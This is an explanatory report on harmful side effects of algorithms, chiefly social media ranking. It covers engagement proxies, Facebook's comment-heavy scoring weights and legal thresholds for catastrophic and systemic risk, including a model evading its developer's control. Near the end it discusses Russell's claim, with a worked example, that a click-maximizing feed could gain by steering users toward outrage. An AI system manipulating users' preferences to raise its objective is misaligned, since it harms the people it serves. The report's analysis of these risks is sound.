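# Unintended side effects of algorithms on society, and whether they could reach catastrophic scale

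## What is an unintended side effect of an algorithm?

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to rank, decide, predict, trade or generate text. Programmers write some algorithms by hand, such as the rule a payroll program uses to calculate overtime. Others, including most spam filters, come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a procedure until it performs well on examples. Both sorts now order the posts on social media, screen claims for welfare benefits, set prices, buy and sell shares, and answer questions. Somebody chose a purpose for each of these algorithms, and an unintended side effect is anything else the algorithm causes while serving that purpose.

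Some side effects are trivial and a few are welcome, but this report is about those that harm people. Because a single algorithm can reach a large part of humanity, several writers have asked whether such harm could one day become catastrophic.

### Objectives, proxies and side effects

In the account that Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, gave to American senators, engineers build machines that achieve objectives, and people supply the objectives. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers two homely examples: programmers define checkmate and design a chess program to pursue it, and a driver tells a navigation app the destination. The machine does the rest. An objective, then, is the quantity that a system's makers build or train it to make as large as possible. (Making travel time as small as possible comes to the same thing.)

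A side effect of an algorithm is an effect on something that its objective leaves out. For example, a navigation app might send a few thousand drivers down a lane past a primary school every morning because the route saves four minutes. The noise and the danger to the children are side effects, and they occur without any malfunction because the app's objective is only to save time.

Much of what people want from software is hard to measure. A video company cannot directly measure whether an evening of videos was worth a viewer's time, so it records whether she clicked and how long she stayed. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy. An exam mark, for example, is a proxy for what a pupil has learned.

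Proxies matter a great deal in recommender systems. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, describes these as software that helps people choose among a large number of items, usually by narrowing them to a small set. Its central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix, Twitter (now X) and Instagram. Search engines and shopping sites are looser cases because their users say what they are looking for. The usual proxy is engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Vendrov and Nixon think these metrics only weakly track what users care about. For example, someone who reads an infuriating quarrel between strangers to the end generates plenty of engagement but may regret the time spent. Stanford HAI's *Your "For You" Algorithm Disagrees with You* reports a study of X that found a similar gap. The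 ranking treated outrage as interest and filled feeds with material at odds with the values users said they held.

Facebook's *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020) denies that the company rewards its news feed teams for increasing the time people spend, and points to a 2018 change that favored "meaningful social interactions" over viral videos and cut use by 50 million hours a day. That was a real sacrifice, but a computer can rank only by what it can count, so the company had replaced one proxy with another.

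Saying that "the algorithm" caused something is slightly wrong. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan argues that a platform's effects emerge from its users' behavior together with its design, including its interface and moderation policies. In one of his examples, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. The politicians wrote those posts themselves, and it is unclear whether they would have written them for a chronological feed. Most disputes over evidence in this field are about counterfactuals like this one, meaning what would have happened without the algorithm or with a different one.

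### What "unintended" can mean

The study of unplanned results is much older than computers. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which examined why deliberate acts so often have unplanned results. He was most interested in organized action, because organizations usually state their purpose and procedure, so an observer can compare the outcome with the statement. An observer can do the same with an algorithm, because its objective is a very explicit statement of purpose.

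Merton gave five causes of unintended consequences. People act in ignorance because they cannot know everything that affects the outcome. They make errors, typically assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the intended result so much that they do not consider what else will follow, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require an act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can defeat itself when people respond to it. For example, a navigation app shows that a side road is clear, and so many drivers take it that it becomes congested. Immediacy of interest is an awkward cause to include, because a company intent on growth could often have foreseen the harm if it had looked.

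Merton used "unanticipated" in his title, but in later work he used "unintended" to mean the same thing, and most social scientists followed him. However, an effect can be anticipated without being intended, as when a doctor prescribes a drug knowing its side effects. Treating the words as synonyms also suits whoever made the decision, because calling a harm "unintended" makes it sound unforeseen. With algorithms, "unintended" covers at least four situations.

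In the simplest, the makers did not foresee the effect. The engineers of the navigation app never thought about the school.

A side effect is also unintended if the people responsible for the algorithm foresaw it but did not want it and had no acceptable way to remove it. For example, a bank knows that its fraud detector will sometimes block an honest customer's card abroad. The bank gains nothing from this and would stop it if it could do so without letting fraudulent charges through.

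A company may also foresee a harm and be able to reduce it, but tolerate it for profit. Suppose the school writes to the app's makers. They work out that avoiding the lane would make their routes slower than a rival's, so they leave the route unchanged. They do not want children to be harmed, but they want the profit more.

Lastly, other people may exploit the system. Vendrov and Nixon observe that recommender systems are under constant attack from intelligence agencies that hope to sway elections and firms that want their websites to rank higher. Facebook reported in 2020 that it had removed more than 100 networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. The engineers who built the feed do not intend the harm, even though the people behind such accounts may.

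An effect can move from one category to another. An unforeseen harm becomes a foreseen one after the first complaint, and what the company does over the following year shows whether it was unwilling or unable to fix the problem. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because the evidence is in internal messages and test results. Leaked documents and court filings are therefore unusually important in this subject.

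### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk also often divide harms into accidents and misuse, based on how the harm comes about rather than what the makers knew. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse happens when a person uses a system for unethical ends, such as making a convincing fake video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories consider only the immediate cause of harm, which is either the system that failed or the person who misused it. They add a structural perspective, in which a technology can lead to harm by changing the incentives and surroundings in which people act, even when every system works as designed and nobody misuses it.

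The railways of 1914 are one example. On one prominent interpretation of the origins of the First World War, interlocking train timetables forced European governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. As a result, defensive decisions made in great uncertainty became steps towards a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but on this account they worked as their builders intended.

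Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a rough test, which is to consider whether changing the behavior of one person or firm would have prevented the harm. If a more careful engineer would have prevented it, it looks like an accident. If stopping one malicious user would have prevented it, it looks like misuse. If the risk would stay much the same whoever was in charge, the cause is structural. They compare structural causes to those of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

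Real cases can fit more than one category. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The apparent accident had a structural cause, and the engineers had knowingly accepted less safety.

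The word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization did wrong, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He contrasted it with "accident", which people use for the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner while still blaming Boeing. But a firm that profits from a bad incentive and resists attempts to change it is part of the structure and can still deserve blame.

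Social media feeds show why structural harm is still a useful category. A feed that ranks posts by engagement changes the incentives of everyone who publishes on it, and politicians and newspapers adapt. A platform that stops ranking by engagement while its competitors continue may lose users to them. All of this can happen without anyone being careless or malicious. If a foreign agency then exploits the feed, the agency is misusing it, but for the company the exploitation is a side effect of how it built the feed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of possible structural harms include monopoly, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy.

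### The argument that the harm could be very large

Stripped down, the argument runs as follows:

1. Algorithms pursue proxies, which differ from what people need or value.
2. Some of these algorithms act on billions of people.
3. Their side effects are hard to see, so correction may come late or not at all.
4. Therefore the harm might become very large.

The reach of these systems is the easiest part to check. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon gathered figures of about a billion hours a day on Facebook, more than a billion on YouTube and 140 million on Netflix. They used a rounded total of 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time every year. They reasoned that if better recommendations would improve that time by just 1 percent, users lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually under the present systems. The 1 percent is a guess, and they allowed that the true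 figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. Their calculation shows how losses too slight for any one user to notice can add up, but not that they amount to a catastrophe. Losses spread so thinly would not bring down a government or start a war by themselves, so anyone who fears a catastrophe has to explain how the small effects would build on one another.

Side effects are hard to see for two reasons. Russell told the senators that the social media companies prevented large-scale experiments by being secretive and failing to deal with researchers in good faith. Even if the companies were open, nobody could take the platforms away from a whole society for years and watch what happens. A harm that researchers cannot measure may be large or small.

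*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a hazard, a source of potential harm, from a risk, which includes how likely and how severe the harm is. By these definitions, the premises describe a hazard but do not establish the size of the risk, which is what the disagreement is about.

In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, warned a mass audience of an existential threat. According to VentureBeat's article of the same name, he saw the threat in "the technology's ability to bring out the worst in society" rather than in the technology itself. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier was blunter, predicting that democracies would degrade, the economy would be ruined and humanity would probably not survive.

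Russell proposes that a system that maximizes clicks can do better by changing its users so that they become more predictable, and he supposes that people with extreme views are easier to predict. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In his testimony, he bases the mechanism on theoretical analysis and simulations, and the link to extremism on common sense. This is weak support for consequences on that scale. In 2021, after criticism from Shah, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative".

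A more modest version of the claim appears in *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, a 2020 discussion among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. One participant thought many of the algorithms' effects were terrible but saw no threat of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Another replied that feeds could be a risk factor, because a deadly pandemic would be harder to fight if they kept everyone's attention on political scandals. This claim is easier to defend than Lanier's prediction because it only requires feeds to make another disaster worse.

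Facebook responded that the film had made social media a "convenient scapegoat", and that polarization and populism existed long before the company. Facebook has an interest in saying so, but writers without that interest agree. Williams, in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, argues that America's problems with truth and trust have older causes, that countries with similar social media use have had different outcomes, and that large experiments on the platforms found little or no change in political attitudes. He does not think the platforms are harmless, and he has only "a moderately strong degree of confidence" that they are not the main cause. David Rothschild, one of the researchers in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*, argues that algorithms mostly reflect what people already want to see.

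Newer evidence complicates the skeptics' case. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, describes an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025, in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds and found that the ranking affects political hostility. The skeptics' case is also limited to social media. An algorithm that wrongly flags a family for benefit fraud, or sells shares into a falling market, can do harm without persuading anyone, so it doesn't matter there that political opinions are hard to change.

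## Where does serious harm end and catastrophe begin?

Whether an algorithm's side effects could become catastrophic depends partly on what "catastrophic" means, and people use the word for events of very different sizes. Californian law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Academics who study threats to humanity usually set it at about 10 million deaths, and use a separate term for a disaster from which humanity would never recover. Two European Union laws use the term "systemic risk" instead, and neither defines it by a number of deaths.

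### Global and existential catastrophe

The best-known academic threshold comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008). The book uses the term loosely for a risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". That wording would cover a feed that made billions of people unhappy, but the editors' numbers are much stricter. As Baum (2009) reports in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, they define a global catastrophe as causing roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which was about a sixth of the world's economic output in 2008. They considered a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses, such as a major earthquake, too small to count. They left the range in between vague because they saw no need for an exact cut-off.

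Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count people affected rather than deaths. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population, or some 800 million people today, and humanity could still recover. One of their historical examples is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or 3 to 6 percent of everyone alive. It meets the threshold only if "affected" includes those who fell ill and survived. The word is too vague to use alone, since Facebook affects far more than 10 percent of humanity by taking up some of their time. But some of the events that Grey and Segerie call catastrophic need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies, or the failure of democratic institutions under sustained disinformation.

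An existential catastrophe is permanent. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in his 2020 book *The Precipice* to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The Black Death does not qualify because Europe recovered, even though about a third of its people died. Ord's definition includes extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. A dystopia could in principle arise without mass death, and is the closest of the three to worries about software that shapes what people believe.

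Bostrom also sorts risks by scope and severity, in a chart that Grey and Segerie reproduce. Scope runs from a single person to almost all future generations, and severity runs from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing". An existential catastrophe is at the far end of both scales. A social media feed that makes everyone's evening very slightly worse is global in scope but close to imperceptible in severity. Much of the difficulty in judging social media comes from this combination of wide scope and low severity.

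### Catastrophic risk in American law

American states needed a threshold for a practical purpose, which was to settle what the leading AI developers must assess and report. California acted first. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

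- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

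New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law. They take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new definition, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, with the same figures, acts and exclusions.

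An ordinary social media feed could not meet this definition, however much harm it did. The laws cover only "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and software that only ranks posts is not general-purpose. If a platform instead ranked posts with a chatbot model large enough to count as frontier, and the feed spread a false rumor that led a mob to kill 500 people, the killings would almost certainly still fall outside the definition. The death toll would be ten times the threshold, but showing people a rumor is not one of the listed acts.

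If a chatbot gave bad medical advice to millions of people and a thousand of them died over three years, each after a separate conversation, nobody could point to a single incident. An earlier draft of SB 53 left more room for such cases. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but allowed them to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The legislature halved the number and removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", so the final law covers smaller disasters but not harm that builds up through separate incidents. It also leaves "serious injury" undefined, so it is unclear whether depression or an eating disorder would count.

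The legislature wrote the law out of concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so none of this is evidence that a feed cannot cause a catastrophe. The law's threshold is also very low by academic standards. It is 200,000 times lower in deaths and 10,000 times lower in dollars than the figures in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, and the crash of one full airliner would exceed it.

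### Systemic risk in European law

Economists use "systemic risk" to mean the danger that a whole financial system, rather than a single bank, will break down. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the idea from research on the bank runs of the 1930s to the regulation that followed the 2008 crisis. Two EU laws have since adopted the term, and each gives it a different meaning.

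In the Digital Services Act, the Council of the European Union (2022) and the European Parliament imposed special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. At least once a year these companies must assess four kinds of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression;
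- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, to children and to people's physical or mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

The law requires companies to examine their recommender systems as a possible cause of risk. It sets no minimum number of victims. Companies must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is, and the preamble suggests that they also consider how many people it could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

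A feed can therefore pose a systemic risk under this law without anyone dying. But the label implies little about the size of the harm. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the four categories a "long list of broad and ambiguous topics", and the first official EU report on them supports that description. According to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, from the Polish telecoms regulator UKE, the EU report covers child sexual abuse material and the addictive use of social media, but also dangerous or counterfeit cosmetics and toys.

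The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a narrower meaning. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the many products that other firms build on the model. Effects on health, safety, rights or "the society as a whole" can all count. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* lists examples including major accidents, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. In July 2026, the EU revised other parts of Article 3 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* but left this definition unchanged.

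The AI Act's definition can cover a leading chatbot but not an ordinary feed, because the feed's ranking software is not a general-purpose model. SB 53 excludes ordinary feeds for the same reason. Hacker and colleagues object that the focus on the most advanced models excludes harms that may be just as large. On the reading they find most convincing, a risk is not systemic, however high it is, if it is about as high in older models as in the newest ones. A model can even lose the systemic-risk label when a better one appears, although people keep using it as before. A code of practice from July 2025 narrows the focus further by specifying four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Apart from manipulation, this list is close to the one in SB 53.

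Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act does the better job, and they propose four criteria of their own: the scale of the damage, whether it is irreversible, whether failures can cascade from one system to another, and whether the harm to a group exceeds the sum of the harms to its members. The last criterion matters most for social media. For example, if false posts about polling places keep enough people at home to change the result of an election, they harm the whole country as well as the people who didn't vote.

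### Where the definitions differ

A count of victims means little without a threshold for how badly each must be harmed. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death. The AI Act has a separate term, "serious incident", which covers a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongful accusation of benefit fraud might qualify on the last ground, but it would take an enormous number of such accusations for anyone to call them a catastrophe.

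Speed is harder to deal with, because none of these definitions has a time limit. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so they pass 10 million within a decade, yet hardly anyone calls them a global catastrophe. A one-year limit would exclude them, but it would also exclude the First World War, which killed up to 20 million people over four years. The war seems different because it was one connected event and brought down several governments, which suggests that people use "catastrophe" to mean disruption as well as deaths.

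A global catastrophe must also be geographically widespread, although Bostrom and Ćirković allow that some regions may escape. SB 53 has no such condition, and the Digital Services Act covers only risks in the EU. The condition is hard to apply to algorithms, because a company can change its ranking algorithm in a hundred countries on the same afternoon and the worst results may all occur in one of them.

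The definitions of existential catastrophe require that the damage be permanent. Under the Digital Services Act, irreversibility is only one factor a company might consider, and under SB 53 it is irrelevant. Engineers can reverse a change to a feed within hours, which makes it easy to forget that doing so does not reverse the change's effects, such as an election result or a death.

Finally, the definitions differ over how much of the harm the algorithm must have caused. Suppose a pandemic kills 10 million people, and 5 percent of them would have lived if their feeds had not shown them false claims about vaccines. The pandemic is a global catastrophe, but the feeds caused 500,000 of the deaths, well short of the threshold. Under SB 53's wording, all 10 million deaths would count as long as the feeds' contribution was "material". Counting only the deaths that would not have happened without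 the false claims is a fairer way to judge what an algorithm did, because it avoids attributing the whole disaster to each of its contributing causes.

### Whether tiny losses can equal a catastrophe

All the numerical definitions assume harms that somebody would notice. Vendrov and Nixon estimate that users lose 1 million years of healthy life annually from a 1 percent loss on 2.4 billion hours a day, which is a useful test case for harm that nobody would notice. Their unit is the quality-adjusted life year, which equals one year in full health. Health economists use it to measure illness and early death on one scale.

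If 2.4 billion people each supplied one of those hours, each would lose the equivalent of 36 seconds a day, or less than four hours a year, and none would notice. Assuming an early death takes away about 50 years of healthy life, the combined loss would equal 20,000 deaths a year, 400 times the number in SB 53. At that rate, it would still take 500 years to match the 10 million deaths of a global catastrophe.

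Before turning the figure into a score for comparing good causes, Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". He and Nixon gave it a hundredfold margin of error in either direction, which on the same conversion means anything from 200 to 2 million deaths a year. At the upper end, the total would pass 10 million in five years. However, a hundred times 1 percent is 100 percent, so the upper end requires either that the hours be worth nothing or that the harm spill over into the rest of users' lives. Vendrov and Nixon thought such spillovers likely, provided that the studies on mental health and relationships held up.

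The baseline for this comparison is a better recommender system, not a world without any. A user could lose 1 percent by this measure and still be glad to have the service, because some of the loss is a benefit she never had.

Even if the estimate were exactly right, philosophers would disagree about whether billions of tiny losses can be as bad as thousands of deaths. In "Comparing Harms: Headaches and Human Lives" (1997), Alastair Norcross argues that enough mild headaches would together be worse than one person's death. He reasons that it would be worse for some large number of people to lose both legs than for one person to die, and worse still for a much larger number to lose a foot. The same step can be repeated with smaller and smaller injuries until the injury is a mild headache. If "worse than" is transitive, so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than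 C, then the headaches are worse than the death. Norcross adds that people already accept such trades, since most drivers prefer the convenience of a higher speed limit even though a lower one would save lives.

T. M. Scanlon's best-known example on the other side comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones, who works at a television station, and is giving him extremely painful shocks. His rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so at once, no matter how many people are watching. On his theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject, and people can object only on their own behalf. No viewer's objection is nearly as serious as Jones's, and the viewers cannot combine theirs. Scanlon allows that numbers may count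 when the harms are closer in severity, so preventing a great many cases of blindness might compete with saving a life.

Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), also thinks that it makes sense to add up harms of similar gravity, but not when one is terrible and the others are trivial. He thinks a mosquito bite every month for a very long life would be less bad than two years of torture. He recognizes that this is hard to reconcile with each step of a ladder like Norcross's, and he takes seriously the possibility that "worse than" is not transitive. Many philosophers find that harder to believe than the conclusion about headaches. Temkin also warns that judging small burdens one at a time can be a mistake, because a long series of them may fall on the same people. The four hours a year might be trivial for one feed, but the total for everything on a phone might not be.

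Scanlon and Norcross are partly answering different questions. Scanlon is concerned with what people owe to one another, while Norcross compares how bad two outcomes are, which is closer to what a threshold of catastrophe measures. Norcross's argument is hard to fault on that question, but it offers little help when the harm per person is a guess, because a small error in the 1 percent becomes an enormous error in the total when multiplied by billions of users.

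It would help more to know who bears the loss. An average of 1 percent could mean 36 seconds a day for everybody. It could also mean that 99 percent of users lose nothing while the other 24 million get no value at all from their daily hour. At the extreme, a million people might each lose a full year of healthy life. The total is the same every time, but in the last case each loss is grave, and even someone who refuses to add up headaches could agree that a million such losses are a disaster. Studies that report only an average effect cannot distinguish between these possibilities. (The idea of accumulative risk, that many small harms could weaken a society until a shock breaks it, is a claim about cause and effect and does not depend on this dispute.)

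The table sets out the thresholds, with the conditions that most affect an ordinary feed.

| Term | Minimum harm | Other conditions | Could an ordinary feed's side effects meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident, AI Act | One death or serious harm to one person's health; also a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to infrastructure, property or the environment | An AI system leads to it, directly or indirectly | Yes, if the causal link holds |
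| Systemic risk, Digital Services Act | No number; actual or foreseeable harm in four broad areas | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes |
| Systemic risk, AI Act | No number; significant impact on the EU market | Specific to the most advanced general-purpose models; able to spread through products built on them | No, though a leading chatbot's could |
| Catastrophic risk, SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident of a listed kind, involving a frontier model | No |
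| Global catastrophe, Bostrom and Cirkovic | Roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage | Worldwide in scale; no time limit | Only through a much larger event, such as a war or pandemic, or a very large sum of small harms |
| Catastrophic risk, Grey and Segerie | About 10 percent of humanity affected | Recovery remains possible | Only if "affected" means seriously harmed and the harm is very widespread |
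| Existential catastrophe, Bostrom and Ord | Extinction, or the loss of most of humanity's potential | Permanent | Only by helping to cause a collapse or dystopia with no recovery |

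## Why do algorithms cause harm that nobody intended?

Researchers have described several ways an algorithm can cause unintended harm while working as designed. It may optimize a poor proxy for what its designers want, change the people it serves, learn from data it helped create, or repeat one mistake across many institutions. Such harm is harder to fix than an outright malfunction, which is usually easy to correct once somebody notices it. Competition may also discourage a company from fixing a problem it has found.

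### Scoring posts by the wrong measure

A feed has to pick from hundreds of posts in a fraction of a second. The platform may want users who are still happy with the service next year, but as Narayanan points out, nobody has a good way to measure what one post contributes to that. Engagement is more convenient, because the platform learns at once whether a user clicked on what she saw. The ranking software therefore predicts how likely she is to take each of several actions. It multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have chosen, and adds up the results:

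score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + ...

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Twitter was the first major platform to publish its scoring formula. The company, now called X, published a newer version in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that this version gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply about 5, and copying a post's link about 20.

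The best-documented case of ranking weights having unintended effects is Facebook's. In January 2018, the head of its news feed announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that ranking would prioritize posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on leaked documents, gives the details. Users had been commenting, liking and resharing less, and in little over a month Facebook's staff created a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a "significant" comment earned 30. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so a short insult could qualify.

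Suppose one of a user's friends posts a photo of a new baby, and another friend, equally close, posts that people who vote for the other party are ruining the country. The weights below are Facebook's, but the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Points | Baby photo: chance | Baby photo: score | Political post: chance | Political post: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.06 |
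| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6% | 0.30 | 8% | 0.40 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0% | 0.00 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Total | | | 0.80 | | 1.46 |

The political post wins easily, although the user is less likely to respond to it. If every action counted the same, the photo would win by 0.27 to 0.19. Facebook also multiplied scores by a figure for how close the people involved were, which was 0.3 for strangers. Had a stranger written the political post, its score would have dropped to 0.44 and the photo would have come first. The metric did favor friends, as Mosseri had promised, but it also favored friends who started arguments. (The real system was far more complicated. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the number of variables at more than 10,000.)

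Facebook chose the weights after surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful and running experiments on what made people post more. It also tested the metric on some users before launch. But the metric did not distinguish conversations from quarrels. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the company did not appear to have asked about the content of the posts or comments.

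Press coverage, such as *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), focused on the "angry" emoji. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that "love" earned the same five points and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. This is a fair objection to the headline, but it doesn't justify the metric, because most of the points in the example above came from comments, which had no emoji to show whether the writer was pleased.

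In November 2018 a Facebook researcher reported that links on the site got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. The researcher found this first for BuzzFeed and then across 13 other popular publishers and sites. In April 2019 colleagues passed on complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. This estimate is not a controlled measurement, and a party has an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its own negativity. But the parties were admitting to behavior that reflected badly on them, and their account is consistent with the ranking's arithmetic.

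The repairs had the same weakness as the original weights. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 and the weight of an angry emoji to zero, but it still weighted comments far more than anything else. Narayanan suspects that this helped posts designed to provoke comments, and that the repair may have backfired too. Outsiders cannot check this without newer documents.

### Goodhart's law

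In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in writing about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

One reason is that algorithms select for extreme scores. In an ordinary sample of posts, long comments may be a decent sign of friendly conversation. But a feed searches an enormous number of posts for the highest scores, and a post can reach the top because it is unusually good or because it provokes comments for some other reason. The harder the software searches, the more it finds posts of the second kind.

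The other reason is that people adapt to what an algorithm rewards. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and video makers responded with lurid thumbnails. YouTube then switched to predicted viewing time. TikTok gives weight to whether a user watches to the end, which is easiest to achieve with a very short video. Narayanan notes that videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after the company dropped its limit on length.

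The same thing seems to be happening with replies on X. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who read the company's public code, describes labels that X added in November 2026 for posts that fish for replies. A labeled post gets no credit for the replies that the software predicts. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was in force. If it is, people who fish for replies will presumably look for ways to do it without getting the label.

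Measurement is needed to establish how far engagement is from what users want. The best test so far is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers separately collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

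The chronological tweets are the baseline for measuring amplification, the extra reach that ranking gives to some kinds of post. Twitter's ranking amplified anger by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) and hostility towards political opponents by 0.24 SD. An SD measures how much results vary, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Among political tweets alone, the ranking amplified anger by 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets also left people feeling slightly worse about their political opponents.

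The users rated political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, although they rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what these users wanted to read about politics.

The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit measured the effect at only one point in time. The full effect may be larger, because years of ranking had already influenced whom people followed and what those accounts wrote. But it may matter less than it appears to if the bad feelings fade within hours, and experiments on lasting political attitudes have given mixed results.

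### Changing the user

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's tastes stay fixed while the algorithm serves them badly, which is the problem Vendrov and Nixon worried about. Russell makes the stranger claim that software can gain clicks by making its users more predictable.

An algorithm could collect more clicks by changing what a user likes. Suppose a feed shows a woman 100 posts a day about cooking, football and a little politics, and she clicks on 6 of them. If it switches to political outrage, she clicks on only 4 a day for the first ten days, because she doesn't much like it. By the eleventh day she has come to like it and clicks on 10 a day. Over 30 days the varied feed collects 180 clicks and the outrage feed collects 240. Software that maximizes the month's total would switch to outrage, while software that maximizes each day's clicks would keep the varied feed, because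 switching would lose two clicks on the first day.

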